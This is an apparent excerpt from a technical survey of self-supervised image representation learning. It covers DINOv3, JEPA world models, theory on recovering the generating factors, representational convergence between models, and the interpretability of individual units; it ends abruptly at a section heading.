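DINOv3, which Meta released in August 2025, is the strongest case so far for learning image features without labels. Its largest version has about 7 billion parameters, six times as many as DINOv2. Its training loss combines DINO's loss on whole crops, masked prediction of patch features, and a term that spreads the features of different images apart. In the main phase, Siméoni and colleagues trained the model for a million steps, using 4,096 images per step.

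DINOv3's training pictures came from a pool of about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. The researchers grouped the pool into clusters using DINOv2's features and sampled evenly across the clusters, which left 1.7 billion pictures. They added pictures that resembled those in selected research datasets, as well as some research datasets themselves, including ImageNet. One training step in ten, chosen at random, used only ImageNet pictures.

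In a shorter trial, training on this selection instead of the raw pool raised accuracy from 84.8% to 87.2% on ImageNet and from 70.1% to 87.0% on iNaturalist's plants and animals. Web-DINO, a model of the same size that other researchers trained without such curation, reached 85.9% on ImageNet. DINOv3's training used no labels, but people had collected ImageNet's pictures class by class, so the choice of data reflected human judgement about which things are worth recognising.

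#### Losing local detail and getting it back

An encoder of this kind produces one list of features for the whole picture and one for each patch. Accuracy on tasks using the whole-picture features rose throughout training. Segmentation, which uses the patch features, got worse after about 200,000 steps, and in the 7-billion-parameter model it ended below its early level. The patch features had become more like the whole-picture features, so a patch of sky next to a dog carried more information about the dog and less about the sky.

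The remedy, called Gram anchoring, makes use of an earlier copy of the network, from before the damage. For a picture with P patches, let X be the table of patch features, with one row of length 1 per patch. The product XXᵀ, the Gram matrix, lists the similarity of every patch to every other. The extra loss compares the current network S with the earlier copy G:

‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

If two patches had a similarity of 0.2 in the earlier copy and 0.7 now, that pair adds (0.7 − 0.2)² = 0.25 to the loss. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 256 patches, so its similarity matrix has 65,536 entries. The loss constrains only these similarities, not the features themselves. Rotating all the features together leaves every similarity unchanged, so the network can keep learning as long as the same patches still resemble each other.

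The researchers began anchoring only after a million training steps, yet segmentation improved within the next 10,000. Anchoring to an early copy of the model that processed images at double resolution raised the segmentation score on ADE20K from 50.3 to 55.7, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 88.2% to 88.0%.

#### What the frozen features can do

The table compares DINOv3 with its predecessor and the two leading caption-trained encoders, all kept frozen. The tests use linear probes, except for point matching, which needs no training. Higher scores are better on every measure except depth error.

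| Test | DINOv3 | DINOv2 | SigLIP 2 | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, % | 88.4 | 87.3 | 89.1 | 89.3 |
| ObjectNet (deliberately hard pictures), % | 79.0 | 66.4 | 78.6 | 80.2 |
| Plant and animal species, % | 89.8 | 86.1 | 82.7 | 87.0 |
| Average of 12 smaller datasets, % | 93.0 | 92.6 | 93.7 | 94.5 |
| Segmentation (ADE20K), mIoU | 55.9 | 49.5 | 42.7 | 38.9 |
| Indoor depth, error | 0.309 | 0.372 | 0.494 | 0.590 |
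| Matching points between two views, % | 64.4 | 60.1 | 49.4 | 39.9 |

On whole-picture tasks, DINOv3 is about level with the caption-trained models, a little behind on some and ahead on identifying species. On dense tasks it is far ahead, as the theory of transfer predicts. "A dog on a beach" is the right caption wherever the dog stands, so training on captions does little to make a network retain exact outlines and distances. In 2018, Kaiming He and colleagues suspected that ImageNet's labels had the same limitation.

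With larger trained parts on top, the frozen encoder reached 66.1 average precision for detecting objects in COCO and 63.0 mIoU on ADE20K. The COCO score averages over several image sizes and was 65.6 without averaging. The lead is small, since the best fine-tuned rival scored 66.0 on COCO with averaging and 65.3 without. The result is new because the encoder stayed fixed while its rivals adjusted all their weights, so fine-tuning the encoder cannot explain it. Only the detector's 100 million parameters learned from labels, but a linear probe has far fewer, and the detector also trained on a second large detection dataset before COCO.

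DINOv3 comes close to passing Sutskever's 2015 YouTube test, though it was trained on Instagram photographs instead of videos. It matches the alternatives on most recognition tasks, but the test required it to clearly beat them.

### Where labels and captions still help

Specialised tasks with very few examples can reverse the ranking. In *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC*, Hackett, Thudumu and colleagues (2026) graded emeralds by their visible flaws, using four frozen encoders of the same design, each with about 86 million parameters. Their score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for ranking the emeralds perfectly.

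| Encoder | Trained on | Linear probe | Clean stones regraded after adding flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | ImageNet labels | 0.768 | 19% |
| SigLIP 2 | captions | 0.735 | 38% |
| MAE | hidden pixels | 0.636 | 0% |
| DINOv3 (small version) | images only | 0.625 | 5% |

For the last column, Hackett and colleagues painted dark deposits into photographs of 21 clean stones and counted how often the classification changed. It changed most often with the encoders trained on labels or captions. However, the dataset has only 37 emeralds, and the encoders differed in training data as well as objective. A more flexible classifier raised MAE's score to 0.713, but the same classifier scored 0.689 on random numbers. The linear results are better evidence, though still only suggestive.

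Results from a much larger set of cell images are more mixed. *IFC-SSL-Bench* (Yamachui Sitcheu, Fetescu and colleagues, 2026) compared six self-supervised methods with supervised training on microscope images of blood cells. In sorting red blood cells by shape, networks pre-trained without labels needed as little as 5% of the labels to match networks trained on all of them. Supervised pre-training on ImageNet also helped with this task, raising one network's score from 0.816 to 0.922. But in recognising contacts between immune cells, which look less like anything in ImageNet, it lowered another network's score from 0.870 to 0.752.

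Labels can also be used during pre-training instead of only after it. *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Munia, Nayla and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual order, self-supervised pre-training followed by training on labels, with minimising the self-supervised and supervised losses together. Joint training did well with few labels and took less time, while the usual order was more reliable in specialised fields. The networks were small, so these results may not hold for encoders the size of DINOv3.

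Captions have the further advantage of linking visual features to words. DINOv3's features lack this link, so nobody can search pictures by description with them alone. To allow such searches, Siméoni and colleagues had to train a text encoder on captioned pictures, as CLIP's developers did, and match it to DINOv3's frozen features.

### Predicting the features of the next frame

V-JEPA 2, which learned by predicting hidden parts of videos, scored 73.8% on a test of recognising actions such as pushing something from left to right. DINOv3, which learned from photographs and so saw no motion in training, scored 70.1%. DINOv3 did better, by 87.8% to 83.3%, on a test where the objects in view are usually enough to identify the action.

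V-JEPA 2 uses a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. It extends I-JEPA's feature prediction to future frames. Suppose a camera films a car passing a tree. A network that predicts the next frame in pixels can't know where each leaf will be, so it minimizes squared error by predicting a blur. A JEPA can leave the leaves out of its features and predict only the car.

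If the prediction also depends on an action, the result is a world model, which estimates what will happen if a robot does something. Maes and colleagues, with LeCun among them, built a small one. An encoder turns each frame into 192 features z, and a predictor estimates the next frame's features from the current ones and the action a:

ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ)

Minimising ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² alone leads to collapse, because constant features make the error zero. LeWorldModel adds one term to the loss, with a weight of 0.1. To compute it, the method projects a batch of features onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each one are from a normal distribution. Constant features put all the values at a single point, which makes this term large. The method does not need a moving-average teacher or a pre-trained encoder.

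To plan, the program encodes a picture of the goal, tries many random sequences of actions in the model, and keeps those whose predicted final features are closest to the goal's. It samples new sequences around the best ones and repeats this several times. Then it carries out the first few actions and plans again.

LeWorldModel, which has 15 million parameters and trained in a few hours on one processor, beat two other world models at pushing a block into position and at moving a two-jointed arm. One of them, DINO-WM, uses DINOv2's frozen features and took up to 48 times as long to plan. DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube in a three-dimensional scene. Both other models did better than LeWorldModel on the easiest task, moving between two rooms, perhaps because such a simple world has too little variation to fill a 192-dimensional bell curve.

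The features contain physical information that nobody labelled. A linear probe's estimates of the block's angle had a correlation of 0.90 with the true angle, compared with 0.98 for DINOv2's features and 0.75 for the other model's. The model's prediction error also rose sharply when an object teleported, but it did not rise significantly when an object changed colour. These tests all used simple simulated scenes, and the training data included a record of every action.

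The predictor in a JEPA, which fills in hidden patches, may be useful for more than training. Developers normally discard it afterward, but Yamada and Tsai kept theirs and used it on the block-pushing task when something covered part of an object and the picture was blurred. Success rose from 33% to 65%. An older design with its own predictor reached 25%, so the gain depended on how Yamada and Tsai had trained theirs, which included predicting clean features from corrupted pictures.

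### LeCun's case, and robots as a test of it

LeCun thinks that world models, not language models, are the way to human-like intelligence. He left Meta in late 2025 and started a company, AMI, to build world models, with a reported $1 billion of initial funding. In a Paris talk that Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), he said that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but will not lead to real intelligence. He argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online.

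Most of the bits in an image are useless for later tasks. This old problem complicates comparisons of how much data a child and a chatbot have seen, and JEPA addresses it by learning features that can ignore the useless bits. But a good way to learn from video does not rule out further progress from text. The evidence for world models comes from experiments with moving blocks and robot arms, so it is weak evidence about how far language models can go. Language models have meanwhile kept improving, both at predicting text and through later training.

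The largest test of the positive half of LeCun's case is *RoboJEPA* (2026), by Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues. They trained predictors of 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot, on top of a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder. The prediction error L fell smoothly with the amount of training computation C:

L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

Here E is the error that no amount of computation removes, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the error of the two larger models on real-robot video to within 0.0006. A simpler power law was about three times as far off. This kind of predictability helped to justify the cost of large language models.

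In simulation, skills appeared in a sensible order as computation grew. The models first learned to reach for a position, then to move while holding an object, then to go around an obstacle, and finally to push an object to a target. Pushing took about a hundred times as much computation as reaching. Performance on the obstacle task improved reliably only after the researchers trained the models to predict ten steps ahead, rather than two, on their own outputs.

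Zholus and colleagues tested their models on a real robot arm against two models that take written instructions and output actions directly. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | picture | 67 | 50 | 27 |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | picture | 60 | 30 | 21 |
| π0.5 | text | 5 | 0 | 53 |
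| π0-FAST | text | 22 | 12 | 40 |

The researchers warn against treating this comparison as a contest. A picture of the finished task contains more information than a text instruction, and someone has to set up the scene to take it. The text-driven models had also been trained further on data from this type of robot, mostly of picking and placing. This may explain why they did best on the hardest task and failed at lifting. Still, RoboJEPA succeeded about half as often as π0.5 at picking and placing, the only one of the three tasks that involves moving an object to a new place.

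Further scaling alone may not close that gap, because the fitted curves suggest the models are already close to the lowest error their data and training method allow. The encoder also matters, since prediction improved reliably with V-JEPA 2.1 but not with V-JEPA 2.

Most researchers who build world models generate images instead of predicting features. In *From Generation to Simulation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) classified 163 papers that built world models. Of these, 63 used diffusion, which produces images by removing noise, and only five used joint-embedding prediction. The survey covered possible replacements for simulators, which favours models with visible output, so it understates the interest in JEPA. Generated video also helps with interpretation, because a person can see what the model predicts. Zholus and colleagues had to train a separate decoder to turn RoboJEPA's predicted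 features back into pictures.

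## Whether training recovers the factors that produced the data

A linear probe could read a block's angle from LeWorldModel's features, although the model was trained without angle labels. Some researchers think results like this occur because a network may have to learn the factors that produced its data in order to predict well enough.

Write these factors as a list of numbers s, and suppose that a fixed process g turns them into an observation:

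x = g(s)

For a picture, s might hold the position, size and colour of an object, and g would be the camera or the drawing program. The learner is given x but not s or g. The factors are identifiable if the data and some stated assumptions determine them, up to specified changes such as their order.

### Different factors, identical data

Suppose every picture shows an ellipse, where s₁ is how much wider it is than average and s₂ how much taller. Both factors follow a standard normal distribution and are independent. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the axes does not change it. A rotation by 45 degrees gives two new factors:

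u₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

u₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

Here u₁ is overall size and u₂ is elongation, and they too are independent and standard normal. A program could pick u₁ and u₂ at random, convert them to a width and a height, and draw the ellipse. Its pictures would have the same distribution as the originals, so no one could tell from any number of pictures whether the "real" factors are width and height or size and elongation.

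When g is linear, this problem arises only with the normal distribution. For example, two independent factors spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square. Relative to the rotated axes, the square is a diamond, so u₂ must be near zero whenever u₁ is near its maximum. The rotated factors are therefore not independent, and a learner looking for independent factors can reject them.

Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that that solution fails when g can be nonlinear. One can transform each factor so that it is normally distributed, rotate the result, and then reverse the first step. If the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the pair (0.9, 0.2) becomes (1.28, −0.84) on the normal scale, (0.31, 1.50) after the rotation and (0.62, 0.93) at the end. The new factors are again independent and evenly spread, but each depends on both of the old ones.

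Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that for any two or more independent factors with a density, infinitely many alternative sets of factors fit the data equally well, even though every new factor depends on every old one. A method trained only on the observed data cannot tell these sets apart, so to recover the original factors it needs a built-in preference that happens to match how the data arose.

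### Testing disentanglement without labels

By 2018 researchers claimed that several methods could learn disentangled representations, in which each coordinate follows one factor, from unlabelled pictures. Locatello and colleagues tested whether the methods' built-in preferences were good enough to do this. All six methods they tested were variational autoencoders with a change to the loss that was meant to separate the factors. They trained each method on seven datasets of simple objects with known factors, using six strengths for the change and 50 random seeds. They then scored the resulting models, more than 12,000 in total, with six measures of disentanglement.

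The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A run with a bad setting and a favorable seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unfavorable seed.

Lucky runs are also hard to recognise, because the measures of disentanglement need the true factors, which are unavailable in real use. Quantities that do not need them, such as the reconstruction error, were poor predictors of disentanglement. The setting that scored best on one dataset matched or beat a random choice on a different dataset only 59% of the time. The extended version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the measures sometimes differ in what they count as disentangled.

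Researchers had also expected disentangled features to make later tasks easier to learn from few examples. For each model, Locatello and colleagues divided a classifier's accuracy with 100 labelled examples by its accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. This is weak evidence that disentanglement does not help, because few of the models were well disentangled. The only later task was to predict the true factors, so the experiment did not test other possible benefits, such as interpretability.

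### What makes the factors identifiable

Extra information about each observation can rule out the false alternatives. Suppose the ellipses come from a video in which the variance of s₁ is 4 in the first half and 1 in the second, while the variance of s₂ is always 1. Size and elongation have a correlation of 0.6 in the first half, so they cannot be the independent factors. Width and height are independent in both halves.

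Hyvärinen and others extended this idea to nonlinear mixing, with time or some other auxiliary variable in the role of the two halves. Later proofs use pairs of related views, or class labels:

| Extra information | Main assumption about the factors | What training recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Time or another auxiliary variable | independent once the variable is known, with distributions that change enough as it changes | each factor, up to order and a separate rescaling, which may be nonlinear |
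| Paired views | evenly spread over a sphere, with the two views' factors close together | all the factors, up to a rotation |
| Class labels | clustered around a different point for each class | all the factors, up to a linear map |

The second row is the work of Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*. They assumed that g never maps two different settings of the factors to the same observation, and that the partner s′ of a view s has probability proportional to exp(κ sᵀs′), so nearby partners are more likely. The proof has three steps:

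1. With unlimited other examples to contrast with, the contrastive loss measures how well the network's similarities predict which s′ goes with s.
2. At the lowest possible loss the prediction is exact, which requires φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) to equal sᵀs′ times a constant.
3. A map that preserves all these products on a sphere can only be a rotation or reflection, apart from a change of scale.

In simulations with ten factors, a linear function of the learned features accounted for 99.4% of the variance in the true factors, compared with 67% for the raw observations and 99.7% for a network trained directly on the factors. The learned features still accounted for more than 98% in every test that broke one or more of the assumptions about how the factors vary. Recovery failed only when the factors of different examples were closer together than those of paired views, because the network could no longer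 distinguish paired views from views of different examples.

However, the assumed formula treats all directions alike, so it holds only if every factor changes by about the same amount between views. Real training views often change an object's colour a lot but leave its species unchanged, so the network tends to ignore colour instead of recovering it.

### The theorem for ordinary classifiers

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved a similar result for networks trained on labels. Each class c has a central point v_c on the sphere, and the factors of its members scatter around that point with probability proportional to exp(κ v_cᵀs). If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

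log P(c|x) − log P(c′|x) = κ(v_c − v_c′)ᵀs

For a classifier with weights γ_c for each class c, the same difference is (γ_c − γ_c′)ᵀφ(x). At the lowest possible loss, the classifier's predicted probabilities match the true ones, so the two expressions are equal for every pair of classes. If the central points spread out in enough directions, φ(x) must then be a linear function of s.

This is consistent with the earlier example with four binary factors, where features learned for the label (a, b) could omit c. Reizinger and colleagues' model assumes that every factor affects the probability of some class, whereas c had no effect on the label (a, b).

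The proof also relies on classes that overlap. A picture of a cat that looks slightly like a dog has a slightly higher probability of being labelled "dog", and these small differences show where the picture lies within its class. If every picture clearly belongs to one class, the probabilities contain little of this information. In simulations with five factors and 100 classes, linear recovery was 99.8% at κ = 10 but fell to 65.5% at κ = 50, where the classes are much tighter. Real training labels, however, are usually all-or-nothing, which pushes a network towards full certainty and neural collapse.

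The theorem does not apply to ImageNet classifiers for another reason. It assumes that a network has as many features as there are factors, and that there are more classes than features. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but ImageNet has only 1,000 classes.

Reizinger and colleagues nevertheless found that trained networks partly recovered the factors. They trained a network to classify the shape of an object in simple computer-drawn scenes, then used a linear function of its features to predict the object's size. The predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the true size, compared with 0.21 for predictions from the pixels. For the horizontal position of an object in photographs of a real robot set-up, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.14. These tests did not include an untrained network, so some of the gain may come from the network's design. A test on ImageNet classifiers compared trained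 and untrained networks. Linear classifiers could use the trained networks' features to predict most of the attributes that annotators had marked in the photographs, although a few, such as brightness, could also be predicted from the untrained networks.

The same mathematics applies when every training picture is treated as its own class, which needs no human labels. In all but one of the simulated settings, real class labels gave better recovery than these per-picture labels. So the theory gives no general reason to prefer learning without human labels. Recovery depends on whether the labels or pairs carry information about every factor.

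### What "up to a linear map" leaves open

If φ(x) = As for some invertible matrix A, then s = A⁻¹φ(x), so every factor is a weighted sum of features. A linear probe can find each factor from a modest number of labelled examples, which helps transfer.

The theorem is less helpful for interpretation. Each unit computes a row of A times s, which in general mixes all the factors, as the rotation in the earlier example mixed whiskers and grass. With thousands of factors, a typical unit could respond slightly to every one. The theorem guarantees that a direction for each factor exists, but not that anyone can find it without already having labels for that factor.

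Finding the directions without labels requires a further assumption that breaks the symmetry. Zimmermann and colleagues did this by replacing the straight-line distance between views with, for example, the sum of the absolute differences in each factor. Rotation changes this distance, so only the original axes fit, and each feature then matches one factor up to order, sign and scale. In simulations that confined both the factors and the network's features to a box, the average correlation between factors and their matching features was at least 98.6%. Without the box, and with a distance that was the same in all directions, it fell to between 44% and 60%, hardly better than the 47% for raw observations. A linear map could still recover the factors almost perfectly in such cases.

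Researchers can also assume that only a few factors are active in any one observation. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) calls this more realistic than assuming that factors are recoverable up to rotation and similar changes. The dictionary methods that researchers use on language models rely on this sparsity assumption.

### Whether trained networks converge

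Nobody knows the true factors behind photographs or text, but the theory also predicts that if two networks each recover the same factors up to a linear map, a linear map will also connect their features.

One test is to join the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a single trained linear layer. Yamini Bansal and colleagues did this in 2021 and found that self-supervised image networks align closely with supervised ones.

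Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, in which people see only shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and captions are two kinds of shadow cast by the same world, and larger networks would come closer to representing that world.

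The measure compares the ten pictures that a vision model places nearest to a given picture with the ten captions that a language model places nearest to that picture's caption. If two of the ten captions belong to pictures in the first group, the score is 0.2. The final score is the average over 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, and unrelated models would score about 0.01.

Language models that were better at predicting text had higher similarity scores with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, meaning that on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also resembled each other more.

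They suggest three causes. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger networks are better at finding the best one, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions. They also proved convergence for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption. Certain contrastive methods learn features whose products measure how often two things occur together:

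φ(a)ᵀφ(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

In that world, pictures occur together exactly as often as their captions do, so both networks learn the same similarities. Real pictures and captions do not match one to one. For example, Huh and colleagues point out that the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to convey in a picture.

### Tests of the convergence claim in 2026

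Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can appear more similar than smaller ones by chance. Some similarity measures rise with the number of features even when the data are unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances of a high score. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times, repeated the whole comparison each time, and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced.

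The correlation between a common measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between items, and called this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question how much that agreement means. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest are the closest 1%, and they may only show roughly the same kind of thing. When the collection grew to 15 million pictures, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Given a picture of a car, the vision model may now find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models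 still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the test is hard but can be passed.

When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of neighbours instead of a fixed number, the score between vision and language models stayed stable as the collection grew. The two kinds of model therefore share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions improved the score only up to 100 to 250 words, so detail missing from the captions does not explain the whole gap.

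The evidence is mixed on whether language models keep becoming more similar to vision models as they improve. Koepke and colleagues found that recent models did not follow the earlier trend when ability was measured by reasoning tests, and followed it only partly when the tests were closer to text prediction. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. But it agrees that vision and language models remain much less alike than two models of the same kind.

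Even strong agreement would not prove that the networks had found the structure of the world. People took the photographs and wrote the text, often about the same subjects, so the networks may agree because their training data reflect what people pay attention to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that such representations align but rejects the claim that they reflect an underlying reality.

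### Natural abstractions

A related idea in AI safety is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth developed. It holds that many different learners, including people and AI systems, will form the same high-level concepts because the world makes those concepts useful. If the hypothesis is true, there is more reason for the hope Christiano described, that a system might learn human concepts from raw data.

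Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked when one learner's hidden variables must translate into those of another learner that makes the same predictions. Their answer involves two conditions: a variable should account for everything that separate parts of the data have in common, and each part should be enough to determine the variable.

The bias of a coin comes close to meeting both conditions after thousands of tosses. Once you know the bias, the first half of the tosses doesn't help you predict the second, and either half is enough to estimate the bias. Suppose the two halves are independent given Alice's variable, and either half alone determines Bob's variable. Once Alice's variable is known, the halves are independent, yet both must still give the same value for Bob's. This is possible only if Alice's variable already fixes that value, so Bob's variable is a function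 of Alice's.

The theorems allow for small errors in their conditions, which matters because real concepts would meet those conditions only approximately. But they apply only to variables that satisfy the conditions, and they assume learners who already agree on their predictions. They do not show that a trained network represents such variables, or where in the network to look for them.

### The same output from different internals

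Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that a network can produce perfect outputs from badly organised features. Their example is a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones to mutate further. A small network draws each picture by computing each point's colour from its coordinates.

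The researchers took the skull network's design, gave it new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to output the same colours. The resulting picture was effectively identical. Because the input is just a position, they could also display every unit's activity as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers, and particular units corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides became symmetric only at the output.

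Changing one weight in the bred network opened and closed the skull's mouth while leaving the rest of the skull intact, whereas changing single weights in the trained network distorted the picture in ways that made no sense. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's features fractured, because the network computes one concept in several separate places, and entangled, because unrelated concepts affect each other.

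The trained network might hold the same tidy features along different directions, as the theorems on linear recovery allow. Kumar and colleagues reply to this objection that they also looked along other directions in feature space and changed the weights in random directions, which does not depend on the choice of axes. The bred network's output still varied sensibly, while the trained network's did not.

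Even so, this does not contradict the recovery theorems, which describe only what the last hidden layer contains after ideal training on varied data. A network could compute a factor twice by separate routes and still represent it linearly in that layer. The comparison is also unusual because the two networks have such different histories. The bred network came from a long series of pictures that people chose, in which symmetry appeared well before the skull did. The trained network was trained on only one picture, which did little to favor learning symmetry as a general rule.

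The evidence from large models is less direct. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it used separate routines for the same sum. GPT-4 did not make the mistake, which could mean that the routines had merged or that it had learned more of them. A network trained on the board game Othello kept track of the board well, but studies of it found many rules that applied only to particular positions.

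Training on more varied data might also unify the features. Kumar and colleagues suggest testing this by training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then many more, to see whether symmetry eventually appears inside it. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) instead adds a term to the training loss that rewards regular patterns like those found in Picbreeder's networks.

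## When the units of image networks are interpretable, 2013 to 2026

Even when a theorem guarantees that a network recovers the underlying factors up to a linear map, a single unit may not match any one factor. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that the units in the upper layers of an image classifier were no easier to interpret than random combinations of those units. If that held generally, examining units one at a time would be a poor way to understand a network. Later work found that individual units are often easier to interpret than random combinations, but that people understand them less well than a few striking pictures suggest.

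### How researchers examine a unit

A unit in a convolutional network applies the same small filter all over a picture, so it has one value for each position. The simplest way to examine it is to run many pictures through the network and look at the patches where its value is highest. If the patches all show wheels, the unit probably responds to wheels, though it might respond to dark circles.

Feature visualisation synthesises a picture instead. It starts from random noise x and repeatedly changes the pixels so as to increase the unit's activation a(x):

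x ← x + η ∂a(x)/∂x

Here η is a small step size. Backpropagation computes the gradient, as in training, but each step changes the pixels instead of the weights. With most networks, this method alone produces patterns that activate the unit but mean nothing to people. Researchers therefore shift and rotate the picture slightly between steps, which favours patterns that still activate the unit after such changes.

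Neither method gives a score that one can compare across networks. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, built one from the overlap between a unit's activity and labelled concepts. They merged several image collections into a dataset called Broden, which has labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. The procedure is:

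1. For each unit, find the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset.
2. Enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the picture and mark the region above the threshold.
3. For each concept, calculate the intersection over union (IoU) of the unit's region and the labelled one, as in scoring segmentation.
4. Label the unit with its best concept, and count it as a detector if the IoU is above 0.04.

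The threshold of 0.04 is low. If a unit's regions and the wheels in the dataset each cover 1,000 pixels, they need to share only 77 pixels, since 77/1,923 = 0.04. The threshold is low partly because the unit's region is so small. A unit active on 0.5% of the pixels can't score above 0.1 for a concept that covers 5% of them. Other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

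Bau and colleagues measured a layer's interpretability by counting the different concepts for which it had a detector. They checked the automatic labels with human raters, using an AlexNet trained to recognise kinds of place. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for interpretable units, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human labels but only 37% of the automatic ones, because Broden has few names for simple patterns.

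Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the study, sorted the units that people could interpret by type of concept:

| Units in the places network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Interpretable to people | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
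| of which colours and textures | 55 | 98 | 108 | 91 | 35 |
| of which objects and their parts | 2 | 22 | 122 | 144 | 130 |
| of which materials and scenes | 0 | 6 | 17 | 23 | 29 |

### Which training produced more detectors

Networks trained to recognise places had more detectors than networks trained on ImageNet's objects. Detecting ovens and sinks helps a network recognise a kitchen, so a network trained on scene labels benefits from learning to detect many objects. Among designs, ResNet had the most detectors and AlexNet the fewest. But Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the count favours networks with more units, and VGG, an older design, had the most detectors relative to its size. Tripling the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer also produced many more detectors but barely changed accuracy. Increasing the number further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts.

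Zhou and colleagues also examined 12 self-supervised networks, trained on puzzles such as colouring grey photographs or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These had many texture detectors and few object detectors, and Bau and colleagues report that none came close to the networks trained on labels. The colouring network had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input was grey. A network trained to write captions, however, had many object detectors.

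Erhan and colleagues had seen the reverse in 2010, when pre-training without labels seemed to make features easier to interpret. We can't conclude much from either result about learning without labels in general. The puzzles were weak tasks by later standards, and a network can solve some of them largely from texture.

Zhou and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the networks' frozen features and found that accuracy on new datasets tended to rise with the number of object detectors in the network. However, the supervised and self-supervised networks formed two separate clusters, so the correlation may only mean that training on labels increased both. A ResNet trained on ImageNet had the best features for recognising human actions, although the same design trained on places had more object detectors.

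Fine-tuning often changed what a unit detected. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the ImageNet network on places, 139 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer kept their concept. Most of the others switched to a concept that looked similar. A unit for white dogs became a unit for waterfalls, and two other dog units came to detect horses and cows.

### Rotating the units

Bau and colleagues tested Szegedy's claim. They took the 256 values at each position in the last convolutional layer of the places network and multiplied them by a random rotation matrix Q, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of all the old ones. The number of detectors fell by 80%, when it should have stayed about the same if most directions were equally interpretable. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses.

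The rotated features contain the same information, by the algebra that Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues mention. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the rotation made training less effective. They froze the lower layers of a place-recognition network and retrained the upper layers from new random weights. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original features and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

Gradient descent had therefore produced unusually interpretable axes, although training did not explicitly reward interpretability. A probable reason is that rectified linear units set negative values to zero separately for each unit, so applying them along rotated axes would change the network's computation.

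Some training methods weaken this alignment. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations, raised accuracy at recognising places from 50.0% to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the axes rotate more easily during training.

### Whether the network uses its detectors

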